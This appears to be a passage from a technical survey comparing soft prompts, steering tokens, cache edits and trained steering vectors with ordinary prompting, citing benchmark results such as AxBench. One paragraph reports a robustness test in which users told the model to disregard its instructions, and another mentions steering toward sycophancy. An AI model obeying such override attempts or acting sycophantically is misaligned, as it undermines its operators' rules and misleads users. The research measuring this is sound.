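Another small model learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix entry could select a task, with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of 12 entries could also combine two of them, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it scored only 1% on a task that required counting how often each number occurred. The number of parameters was not the obstacle,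 since in a four-layer model a small change to the weights with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix scored 0%.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it new ones. They conclude the same about written prompts and demonstrations, which also reach the model as extra keys and values.

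The strict limit holds only within one layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so attention in the second layer can change. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix can make particular tokens attract more or less attention, but it only rescales the part of each score that depends jointly on the attending token and the token it attends to. They leave open how much this matters in large models.

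### Replies to the limit

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that prefixes do change attention patterns substantially in deep language models. This is compatible with the one-layer result, but makes it a weaker explanation for prefix-tuning's poor performance, because prefix-tuning still did badly in these models. With one training example per class, it scored 21.3% on a set of BigBench tasks in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, while LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, scored 67.4%. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, prefix-tuning scored 52.0% and LoRA scored 61.4%.

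Wang and colleagues blame the competition for attention between the prefix and the input. Suppose all keys get the same score. One extra entry among four tokens has a weight of 0.2, as in the example above, but among 99 tokens its weight is only 0.01. A long text therefore drowns out a short prefix, while a long prefix can drown out a short question. Their remedy adds a trained term to the attention output instead of making it compete for weight:

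$$o' = o + \phi(q)^{\top} M$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query and $M$ is a trained matrix. This version scored 71.2% on the Llama model and 76.6% on Qwen. $M$ also makes the method more flexible than a prefix, so the improvement does not come only from removing the competition.

Several theoretical results seem to contradict the limit. Petrov and colleagues later proved that, for suitably chosen weights, a transformer with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, construct soft prompts with which even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions. In both cases, the prompt contains most of the information about the function. A proof that a prefix exists does not mean that training can find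 it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes about the result on prefixes. The approximation can also require a large prompt or network. Hsu and Lai's construction trades off the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. On this view, even the best prompt can produce optimal behavior on only some tasks, and the others require changing the weights.

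### Soft prompts on recent models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, used soft prompts to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. For each pair of models from before and after this training, they collected correct answers from the trained model (the "expert") and trained a soft prompt of 256 input vectors to make the original model give the same answers. In 22 of 23 tests on math, coding and agent tasks, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the expert's improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Qwen3-32B solved 24.9% of the problems, its expert solved 44.1%, and Qwen3-32B with a soft prompt solved 45.7%. The soft-prompt scores are the best among the prompts they evaluated, so a typical prompt may do somewhat worse.

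This does not refute Petrov and colleagues, because reinforcement learning may itself mostly bring out skills that a model already has. The soft prompt mainly made one math model check its intermediate results, which it could presumably do before. It closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' word probabilities, but written instructions with the same aim closed at most 2.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also combined soft prompts by placing them one after another. They separately trained four prompts for a 4-billion-parameter model, one each for math, code, science and following instructions. The model averaged 50.4 across four tests of these skills without a prompt, 65.4 with the matching prompt for each test and 67.8 with all four prompts on each test. Reversing the order of the prompts made almost no difference. The prompts interfered with each other a little. Adding the code prompt lowered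 the score for following instructions from 66.7 to 64.6, but adding the math prompt raised it again. In half of the training examples, the researchers had put unrelated text before the soft prompt to prepare it for use with others. Without this step, the combined score was 64.5.

### Steering tokens

Radevski and colleagues reduced the soft prompt to one vector per behavior, which they call a steering token. To train the token for Spanish, they run the same frozen model twice. One copy receives a question with a written instruction to answer in Spanish, and the other receives the question followed by the steering token. Training adjusts the token's embedding until the second copy's word probabilities match the first's:

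$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(P(y \mid x, I_b)\ \big\|\ P(y \mid x, e_b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $I_b$ the instruction and $e_b$ the steering token. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Each token starts from the average embedding of the words in its instruction, and training uses ten phrasings of the instruction so that the token does not depend on one of them.

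A second stage trains a token for "and". The copy with written instructions receives two instructions, such as "answer in Spanish" and "use 10 to 50 words". The other copy receives the two corresponding steering tokens with the "and" token between them. Only the "and" token changes in this stage, and an extra term in the training loss keeps its direction perpendicular to those of the behavior tokens. As a result, the token should encode how to combine behaviors in general rather than information about a particular pair.

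Radevski and colleagues chose 15 behaviors that a program can check, covering five languages, four ranges of length, three styles of capitalization and the number of sentences. They trained the "and" token without four of these: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each of the four still had its own steering token. The "and" token was also trained only on pairs of behaviors, never on combinations of three.

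The table gives the percentage of replies from Qwen3-8B that met every requirement, averaged over all orders of the behaviors. "Held out" means the combination included at least one of the four behaviors that were not used in training the "and" token.

| Method | Two behaviors | Two, held out | Three behaviors | Three, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
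| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Steering tokens matched instructions on familiar behaviors and beat them by about five points on the held-out ones. Instructions involve no training, but they also did worse on the held-out combinations because some of those are harder. German capitalizes all nouns, for instance, which makes it awkward to combine with title case. The "and" token clearly matters, since replacing it with the embedding of the ordinary word "and" gave only 47.1% in the hardest setting.

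The near-zero scores for contrastive activation addition are weak evidence about steering in general. Its outputs were broken, with an average quality of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that the vectors were too strong or poorly placed. Exact word counts are also an unsuitable target for a method that shifts tone and attitude. The comparison with instructions is more informative, and the gap was smaller on other models. With three behaviors, some of them held out, the tokens scored 39.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and instructions scored 40.2%. On OLMo and Gemma models, the tokens scored about two points lower than instructions. Combining the two scored higher than instructions alone on all seven models in this comparison, reaching 52.9% on that Llama model.

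Order matters more for steering tokens than for instructions. With three behaviors, the best and worst orders differed by 25.5 points on average for tokens and 18.1 for instructions. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behavior, answering in the JSON data format, the difference for tokens grew to 60 points in Qwen3-14B. In that test, tokens had an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions and 67.5% for both together.

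The limit on prefixes does not directly apply to steering tokens, because they come after the question. A soft prompt placed first has the same keys and values whatever follows it, but a steering token placed last attends to the question, so its keys and values in the deeper layers can differ from question to question. Petrov and colleagues explicitly left open the case of tokens placed after the question.

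Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, train a single embedding from definitions instead of instructions. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained the token's embedding to help a frozen Llama model predict the rest of the text. The trained token can be used in an ordinary sentence, such as a request not to generate hallucinations. On 1,000 trivia questions, this request lowered the share of made-up answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The same request with the plain word "hallucinations" gave 19.1% made-up and 15.5% correct answers, so the trained token had no clear advantage on this test.

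### Changing stored keys and values

Belitsky and colleagues' cache steering, a one-time edit to stored keys and values, needs no training. To get vectors that encourage step-by-step reasoning, they build pairs of prompts with the same solved examples, one including the reasoning and the other only the final answers. They take the difference between the two prompts' keys and values at the last token and average it over the pairs. At run time, they append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt so that the edited entry is already in the cache when the model starts its answer.

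According to the formula for a head, adding $c^v S^v$ to the value of an entry with attention weight $w$ changes the head's output by $w\,c^v S^v$. Most single entries have a small weight, which may be why the value vectors worked best at a strength of about 6. The keys worked best at a much lower strength. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the best result came at 0.3, though strengths from 0 to 0.4 made little difference.

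Belitsky and colleagues tested six small models on four sets of questions. These are the accuracies for two of the models, with the usual prompt "Let's think step by step" for comparison.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Step-by-step prompt | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 74.32 | 77.13 | 79.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, grade-school math (GSM8K) | 68.54 | 71.57 | 67.17 |
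| Llama 3.2 3B, physical common sense (PIQA) | 69.42 | 76.93 | 73.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions | 83.11 | 84.98 | 85.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school math | 76.34 | 77.56 | 75.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, physical common sense | 80.03 | 81.61 | 82.86 |

Across 24 combinations of model and test, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20, contrastive activation addition in 19, and the five-word prompt in only 13. Much of its success came on the science questions, where all six models improved. On math, where step-by-step reasoning should help most, it beat the prompt in two of the six models. When the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, math accuracy was slightly lower with cache steering in five of the six. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each model and test.

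The results were better on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Cache steering raised accuracy on a subset of competition math problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On graduate-level science questions, cache steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%, and using both raised it to 48.0%.

Cache steering reliably made answers longer. The average reply from Llama 3.2 3B grew from 160 tokens to 285. With the step-by-step prompt, the average was 181. The edit adds almost no time per token, but longer answers take longer to produce.

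Vectors made from solutions written in different styles can also change how a model lays out its reasoning. Belitsky and colleagues made one vector for each of five styles and applied them to a model with only 360 million parameters. The replies matched the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and 90% for analogies, but only 15% for a format with labeled premises and inferences. The researchers suspect that this format was rare in the model's training data.

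### Adding entries computed from text

Software can also add new entries to the cache without training them. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on a written reminder, such as a description of a personality, and stores the resulting keys and values. Only selected attention heads, in 5 of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B, can use them. The method also adjusts how much attention the reminder gets by correcting for its length and adding a chosen number to its score. This sets $a$ in the earlier formula partly by hand, which reduces the competition that Wang and colleagues identified in prefixes.

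The method did best when the desired style changed partway through a conversation. Liu and colleagues had a language model judge how much more closely the later replies matched the new style than the old one. On Qwen3-30B, the stored reminder scored 0.82, contrastive activation addition 0.53 and a written instruction 0.44. However, the judge rated the replies' quality lower with the reminder (7.8) than with the instruction (8.5). When the reminder contained advice on solving problems, accuracy on physics questions was 76.9%, compared with 75.4% when the advice was in the prompt. On advanced math, accuracy was higher with the prompt, at 67.3% compared with 63.8%.

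### Changing only the values

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) starts from a simpler use of the cache, which is to process a set of facts once, store the result and load it before each question. On 700 questions, this gave exactly the same outputs as including the facts in the prompt, provided the formatting matched.

Pustovit then changed the stored numbers. The vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and the other careless. Applying the difference to both keys and values at full strength left only 27% of the outputs coherent. Pustovit attributes this to rotary position encoding, a common technique in which the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position. Two otherwise identical keys at different positions therefore contain different numbers, and arithmetic on them mixes content with position. Values are not rotated, so Pustovit changed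 only those:

$$V^* = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}), \qquad K^* = K$$

Belitsky and colleagues changed keys without such damage, but at less than half that strength and at a single token. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by storing their keys before rotation.

Changing only the values raised Qwen3-8B's average score for defensive coding habits, such as checking for errors, from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised it to 3.67. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 1.47 to 2.47 with the vector and to 3.80 with text. In both models, the vector produced about 43% of the improvement that text did. The test had only 15 coding tasks. Qwen's code deteriorated badly when the vector's strength rose from 2 to 3. Changing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect in Qwen and most of it in Llama.

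One cache could hold both facts and steering, but only if the steering was weak. In a test with a vector for formal, detailed writing, Qwen answered 72.5% of questions correctly with the facts alone and 73% when the vector was added at a strength of 0.7. At a strength of 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

Pustovit claims, without proof, that no text could produce the changed cache. Counting makes this very plausible. In gpt-oss-120b, a one-token text can produce at most 201,088 different caches, one for each vocabulary entry, while software can set each of the 36,864 stored numbers freely. The same imbalance holds at any fixed length, so almost all possible caches correspond to no text of that length. Text might still achieve the same effects as these caches. In Pustovit's experiment, ordinary text changed the code more than the vector did.

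## Trained vectors and the comparison with prompting

Most of the comparisons with prompting so far covered only a few behaviors each, and their results were mixed. In January 2025, *AxBench* compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, using one scoring method, and found steering "far behind" the other two. Several groups have since tried to close the gap, mostly by training vectors instead of computing them from averages.

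### How AxBench works

Each test combines a concept with an unrelated request. If the concept is baseball and the request is for a poem, the model should write a poem that includes baseball. For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and the software puts that instruction before the request. The steering methods leave the request unchanged and modify the model's activations or weights.

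GPT-4o-mini also grades every reply with a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brings in the concept ($C$), how well it carries out the request ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a good poem that doesn't mention baseball scores the same as a reply that only repeats the word "baseball". Every other reply scores at least 1, so a method that averages 0.15 must have scored 0 on at least 85% of its replies.

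For each concept, the benchmark supplies 144 training replies, 72 that contain the concept and 72 that don't. Researchers choose the steering strength using five requests and report the score on five others. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) lists these AxBench results for two instruction-following models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with the steering vectors added at layer 20.

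| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the prompt's activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting came first on both models, with a tiny lead over LoReFT and fine-tuning on the smaller model and a large lead on the larger one. Difference of means failed on most replies.

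### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to express an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, name each one based on the texts in which it is active, and steer the model by changing the feature's weight.

This last-place result is surprising because AxBench took its concepts from the labels of such features. The labels may be the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labeled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", so the researchers could look for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely active on others. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

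To steer, they set the chosen feature's weight to a fixed value $\alpha$. If its weight was $z$ and its direction is $d$, the activation changes to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

This is ordinary steering, except that a token that already expresses the feature gets a smaller push. On several forums, Gemma 2 9B now scored about as well as it had with LoRA in AxBench, roughly three times the original result for sparse autoencoders. It still scored lower than it did with prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

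The improvement shows that some features steer well, but the test was easier than AxBench because the researchers kept only features that closely matched a tag. They also chose a separate strength for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen see this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, better suited to checking what a feature represents than to use in a product.

### Training one vector per concept

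*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, the best vector method in the original comparison. It uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model more likely to produce the example replies containing the concept. This takes more computation than averaging activations, but it optimizes the vector for its effect on the text, which difference of means doesn't take into account when computing the vector.

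Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that the training goal was too weak. Developers train chat models partly on preferences, by showing them a better and a worse answer to the same request, whereas ReFT-r1 learns only from the better one. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses both an answer with the concept, $y_c$, and an ordinary answer, $y$, to the same request $x$. With the vector added, training tries to increase

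$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the answers' lengths keeps a long answer from scoring lower merely because it is long. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model gives the answer with the concept a low probability. An answer about programming that mentions a bridge, for example, is very unlikely, so it gets a large weight. A second term trains the vector so that the model prefers the ordinary answer when the software projects the vector out of the activation.

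| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector, standard training | 0.568 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The Gemma 3 scores come from a smaller set of 100 concepts and longer replies, so they can be compared only within a column. RePS beat prompting on the smallest model when it was used to train LoRA instead of a vector. In a second test on that model, with both the concepts and the steering at layer 10, the single vector also beat prompting, 0.756 to 0.698. Prompting did much better on the three larger models.

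The preference objective accounts for only part of the progress. On Gemma 2 9B, ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630, and a single vector trained with the standard objective now scored 0.788. Wu and colleagues varied the steering strength at random during training, which made training more stable, and searched widely for good settings. RePS added another 0.104 on that model, but only 0.011 and 0.041 on the Gemma 3 models.

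They also used the vectors in reverse, to keep a concept out of a reply. Prompting was better at this too, scoring 1.447 on Gemma 2 9B against 1.100 for RePS. The vectors did better when the user's message told the model to disregard its instructions. The test used 20 rules that a program could check, such as whether a reply includes a telephone number. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.734 and the written rule 0.275. The software adds the vector whatever the message contains, so a user can't argue with it as they can with a written rule. The advantage was less certain on the Gemma 2 models. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the written rule's 0.561.

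### Vectors that depend on the prompt

Training a new vector for every concept is slow, so Sun and colleagues train a second network, HyperSteer, to generate the vectors. HyperSteer starts as a copy of the main model with its later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept, attends to the main model's activations on the user's request, and outputs one steering vector, which it adds at every token. Training on about 16,000 concept descriptions lets HyperSteer produce vectors for concepts that were not in its training data.

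| | Familiar concepts, 2B | New concepts, 2B | Familiar concepts, 9B | New concepts, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer without the request | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |

HyperSteer matched prompting on concepts from its training, even with new requests, but scored about 0.15 lower on new concepts. When the second network received only the concept (last row), it produced the same vector for every request, and the scores fell sharply. Woo and colleagues had found a similar loss when they replaced demonstrations with one fixed vector.

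Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for further clues in what a prompt does to activations. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran them through the model with and without the instruction, and compared the activations at each token. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas standard steering pushes every token equally hard. Their method keeps a single direction $s$ but computes the strength from the activation itself:

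$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,s$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $s$ so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones, or so that the model produces the prompted reply. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best versions compare favorably with prompting on AxBench. A later paper, *DIAL* (2026), lists their single-layer version at 0.900 on Gemma 2 9B, which is close to RePS and well short of prompting.

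### Moving activations along a learned path

In May 2026, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single push with several smaller ones. Their method, Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), trains a small network $v$ that receives the current activation $h_k$, a description of the concept $c$ and a time, and outputs the direction in which to move next. It takes $N$ steps over a total time $T$:

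$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\; v\!\left(h_k,\; \tfrac{kT}{N},\; c\right)$$

The software then passes the last activation to the next layer. If $v$ always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to $T$ times that vector, which is ordinary steering with strength $T$. Because the network recalculates the direction after each step, the path can bend and can differ for each token's activation.

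With three steps and $T = 2$, FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. FLAS used the same strength for every concept, unlike the methods that choose a strength for each one.

Jin and colleagues conclude that good steering requires curved paths, and some of their results support this. In a version with ten steps, the early steps pointed in a very different direction from the later ones. Taking one step instead of three lowered the score on the smaller model from 1.015 to 0.837. But the one-step version still scored above the published results for HyperSteer and prompting, which means that much of the improvement comes from something else. One possible source is that the method calculates a separate change for each token. The changes at different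 tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

Performance on new concepts also rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of training concepts from 9 to about 16,000, and it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. FLAS is therefore suited to someone who wants to steer toward many concepts, but it would be an inefficient way to get a single vector, such as one for politeness.

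### What FLAS and HyperSteer cost to run

A fixed vector adds almost nothing to the running time. Jin and colleagues measured the running time of the alternatives on one A100 graphics processor, with one request at a time. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Processing the prompt | Each generated token | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.0 ms | 57.2 ms | none |
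| Difference of means | 59.8 ms | 57.0 ms | none |
| HyperSteer | 182.3 ms | 57.9 ms | 9.17 billion |
| FLAS | 93.6 ms | 79.5 ms | 255 million |

HyperSteer runs its large second network once, before the reply starts, while FLAS runs a much smaller one three times for every token. A 128-token reply takes about 10 seconds with FLAS and 7 to 8 seconds with HyperSteer or no steering. On the smaller Gemma, FLAS slowed generation by 52%. Jin and colleagues expected to cut the extra time per token to about 20% on the larger model with better software, but they had not yet done so.

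They add that the AxBench version of prompting also takes extra work, because a more capable model has to write an instruction for each concept. The model does this only once per concept, though, and a person could write the instruction instead.

### A closer comparison with prompting

FLAS's lead over prompting on the larger model was only 0.022, and the two scores came from different tests. Jin and colleagues took the prompting score from earlier work. For FLAS, they had to choose their own held-out concepts because the original list was not public, and they allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, where AxBench allows 128. The choice of concepts alone could account for the lead. When they drew different sets of 100 concepts on the smaller model, the average usually fell within 0.038 of the overall mean, a margin larger than the 0.022 lead. FLAS's lead of 0.253 on the smaller model is too large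 to explain this way.

In October 2026, *DIAL* tested FLAS and prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model under the same conditions, with the 100 held-out concepts that Jin and colleagues had chosen and the 128-token limit. FLAS came close to prompting but did not beat it, scoring 0.987 to prompting's 1.060 on those concepts and 0.997 to 1.049 on AxBench's main set. *DIAL* did not rerun the 2-billion-parameter model, where FLAS had its large lead.

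The new method in *DIAL* learns from prompting directly. At each token, the researchers compute two sets of probabilities for the next word, one with a written instruction and one without, and combine them:

$$\log p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{without}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{with}} + \text{constant}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this gives the ordinary prompted model. At 0.5 the instruction has less influence, and at 2 it has more than any normal prompt would give it. This technique, classifier-free guidance, needs no training, but it runs the model twice for every token. DIAL trains a small network to change the activations so that a single run without the written instruction gives similar probabilities. The network takes the instruction and $\alpha$ as inputs, so it works for many instructions and strengths.

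| Method, Gemma 2 9B | Score on new concepts |
|---|---|
| FLAS | 0.987 |
| Prompting | 1.060 |
| Guidance with two runs, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.115 |
| DIAL, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.765 |
| DIAL, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.036 |
| Prompt and DIAL together, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.218 |

DIAL at $\alpha = 1$ should reproduce the prompt's effect, but it scored well below the prompt. It reached a similar score only when its target was set to twice that effect. Putting the instruction in the prompt and also steering toward it scored highest, at least 0.15 above either method alone. Radevski and colleagues also found that steering tokens worked best alongside written instructions.

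Steering also gave finer control than prompting over how strongly the concept appeared. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 increased DIAL's average concept grade smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42. Prompting the model to follow the instruction at a level between 0 and 2 did not reliably produce the same range.

DIAL takes less compute than the earlier methods that accept any concept. Training took about 4 GPU-hours, compared with 19 for FLAS and 102 for HyperSteer. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, a model steered with DIAL produced 96 to 99% as much output per second as the unsteered model, compared with 84 to 86% for FLAS.

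These results don't show whether steering can match prompting on larger models. Wu and colleagues had found a wider gap between prompting and a trained vector at 12 and 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. FLAS and DIAL have closed most or all of that gap on Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model far less capable than current ones. Prompting should have an advantage on models that follow instructions better, though those models may also respond better to steering.

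### Does AxBench favor prompting?

Every concept in AxBench has a short English description, such as "terms related to apple trees" or "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", which a prompt can include. A tone that is easy to recognize but hard to describe would be a fairer test of a method that doesn't rely on words, but AxBench has no such concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen raise the related objection that developers train these models specifically to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. They accept that this matters little to someone who just wants the better method.

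But the steering methods also benefit from the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini used them to write the example replies that the vectors come from, and HyperSteer, FLAS and DIAL take them directly as input. Most of the steering methods can also adjust their strength for each concept, which prompting can't do. So the fact that the concepts are easy to name can't be the only reason difference of means scored so badly.

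The best evidence that the choice of task matters comes from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which compared a new steering method with prompting in three models. Prompting did better on AxBench, but the steering method did better in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality traits and emotion. The researchers suggest that prompting did better on AxBench because explicit instructions are especially effective at controlling topics. They tuned the steering method's settings for each test, which may account for some of its success.

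Prompting does even better when the instruction is precise. *DIAL* used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as giving the answer in a particular format. Gemma 2 9B met all the requirements in 72.8% of cases when they were in the prompt. Steering alone reached at most 53.8%, even though this version of DIAL was trained on such instructions. Combining the two reached 77.4%. The steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues did work as well as written instructions for rules of this kind, but they are placed in the context, so they work more like a prompt.

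The grading may also be a problem. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that matched the concept but still got a 0 for it. Jin and colleagues published an example in which the question was about caring for a wooden table and the concept was "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". The prompted model compared the care of the table to "a number's precise digits" and got a 0, while FLAS used numbered steps, intervals and percentages and got a 2. In a small trial with Danish students, however, Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the automatic grader was biased toward one method.

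The grading is generous to steering in one respect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only in the reply's fluency and in how well it follows the request. A vector that made the model worse at arithmetic would lose points for it only if the request involved arithmetic.

AxBench's choice of concepts favors prompting, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. Its result still holds for the situation it tests. Someone who can describe what they want in a short phrase and is using a model with at least 9 billion parameters has little reason to expect a vector alone to work better than a prompt.

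### Steering summaries

Tone and sentiment are more typical targets for steering vectors than apple trees. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) compared steering with prompting on summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The study tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector was an ordinary difference of means, computed from 100 pairs of texts. Prompting meant adding a short request, for example to emphasize optimistic viewpoints or to use simple language.

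The table gives averages for news summaries written by the smallest Llama model. The "less" and "more" prompts discourage or encourage each property. In the last row, the prompts ask for complex or simple language, and a lower number means an easier text.

| Property | Neutral prompt | "Less" prompt | "More" prompt | Steering at −2 | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a topic | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
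| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.27 | −0.55 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 7.19 | 5.00 | 6.69 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

At a strength of 1, steering did about as well as the prompt. At a strength of 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment. The prompt was better at making the summaries more complex. Prompting improved more with model size, so the two methods were about equally effective in larger models.

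"Stronger control" here means a larger change in the measured property, which is not always an improvement, since a summary of a mildly hopeful story should be only mildly hopeful. When the researchers steered strongly toward positive sentiment, the models sometimes added good news that was not in the article. At even higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. These problems became substantial at strengths above 2, though larger models resisted them better. Prompting had almost no effect on summary quality, but it was tested at only one setting per direction, so a more forceful request might have produced a larger change.

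Difference of means did much better here than on AxBench, probably because the tasks differ. Small changes to many words can make a summary more positive, and adding a constant vector suits that kind of change. On AxBench, a reply must include a specific topic while discussing something else, and it gets no credit if it leaves the topic out.

Combining steering with prompting again worked best. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, shifting average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction took a steering strength of 0.5 with a prompt and about 1.5 without one. At the same strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did, so its benefit comes from allowing weaker steering.

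Braun and colleagues also tried turning off the vector at tokens where the activation was already further in the wanted direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect. They recommend steering for broad properties such as style or sentiment, and prompting for specific instructions and for one-off requests, where collecting 100 pairs of texts would take more effort than writing a sentence.

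## How a steering vector and a prompt can have the same effect

A prompt can affect a reply only by changing the model's activations, so in a loose sense every prompt is a form of steering. It is less clear whether a change as simple as adding one vector can replace a prompt, or whether text can replace a vector. The answer depends on whether one compares a single attention head, the whole model's activations or only the replies.

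### Replacing one prompt token in one attention head

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that a steering vector and a prompt can have exactly the same effect in one attention head. It compares two ways of changing the head's output at a later token. One appends a token $p$ to the prompt, and the other leaves the text unchanged and adds a vector $r$ to the activation of its last token, $t$. Everything else stays fixed, including the later token's query $q$.

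Before normalization, each token $j$ has the attention weight

$$a_j = e^{\,q^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{D_h}}$$

In the prompted run, tokens $t$ and $p$ both contribute to the head's weighted average of values. In the steered run, token $t$ makes the same contribution alone if its weight and value become

$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

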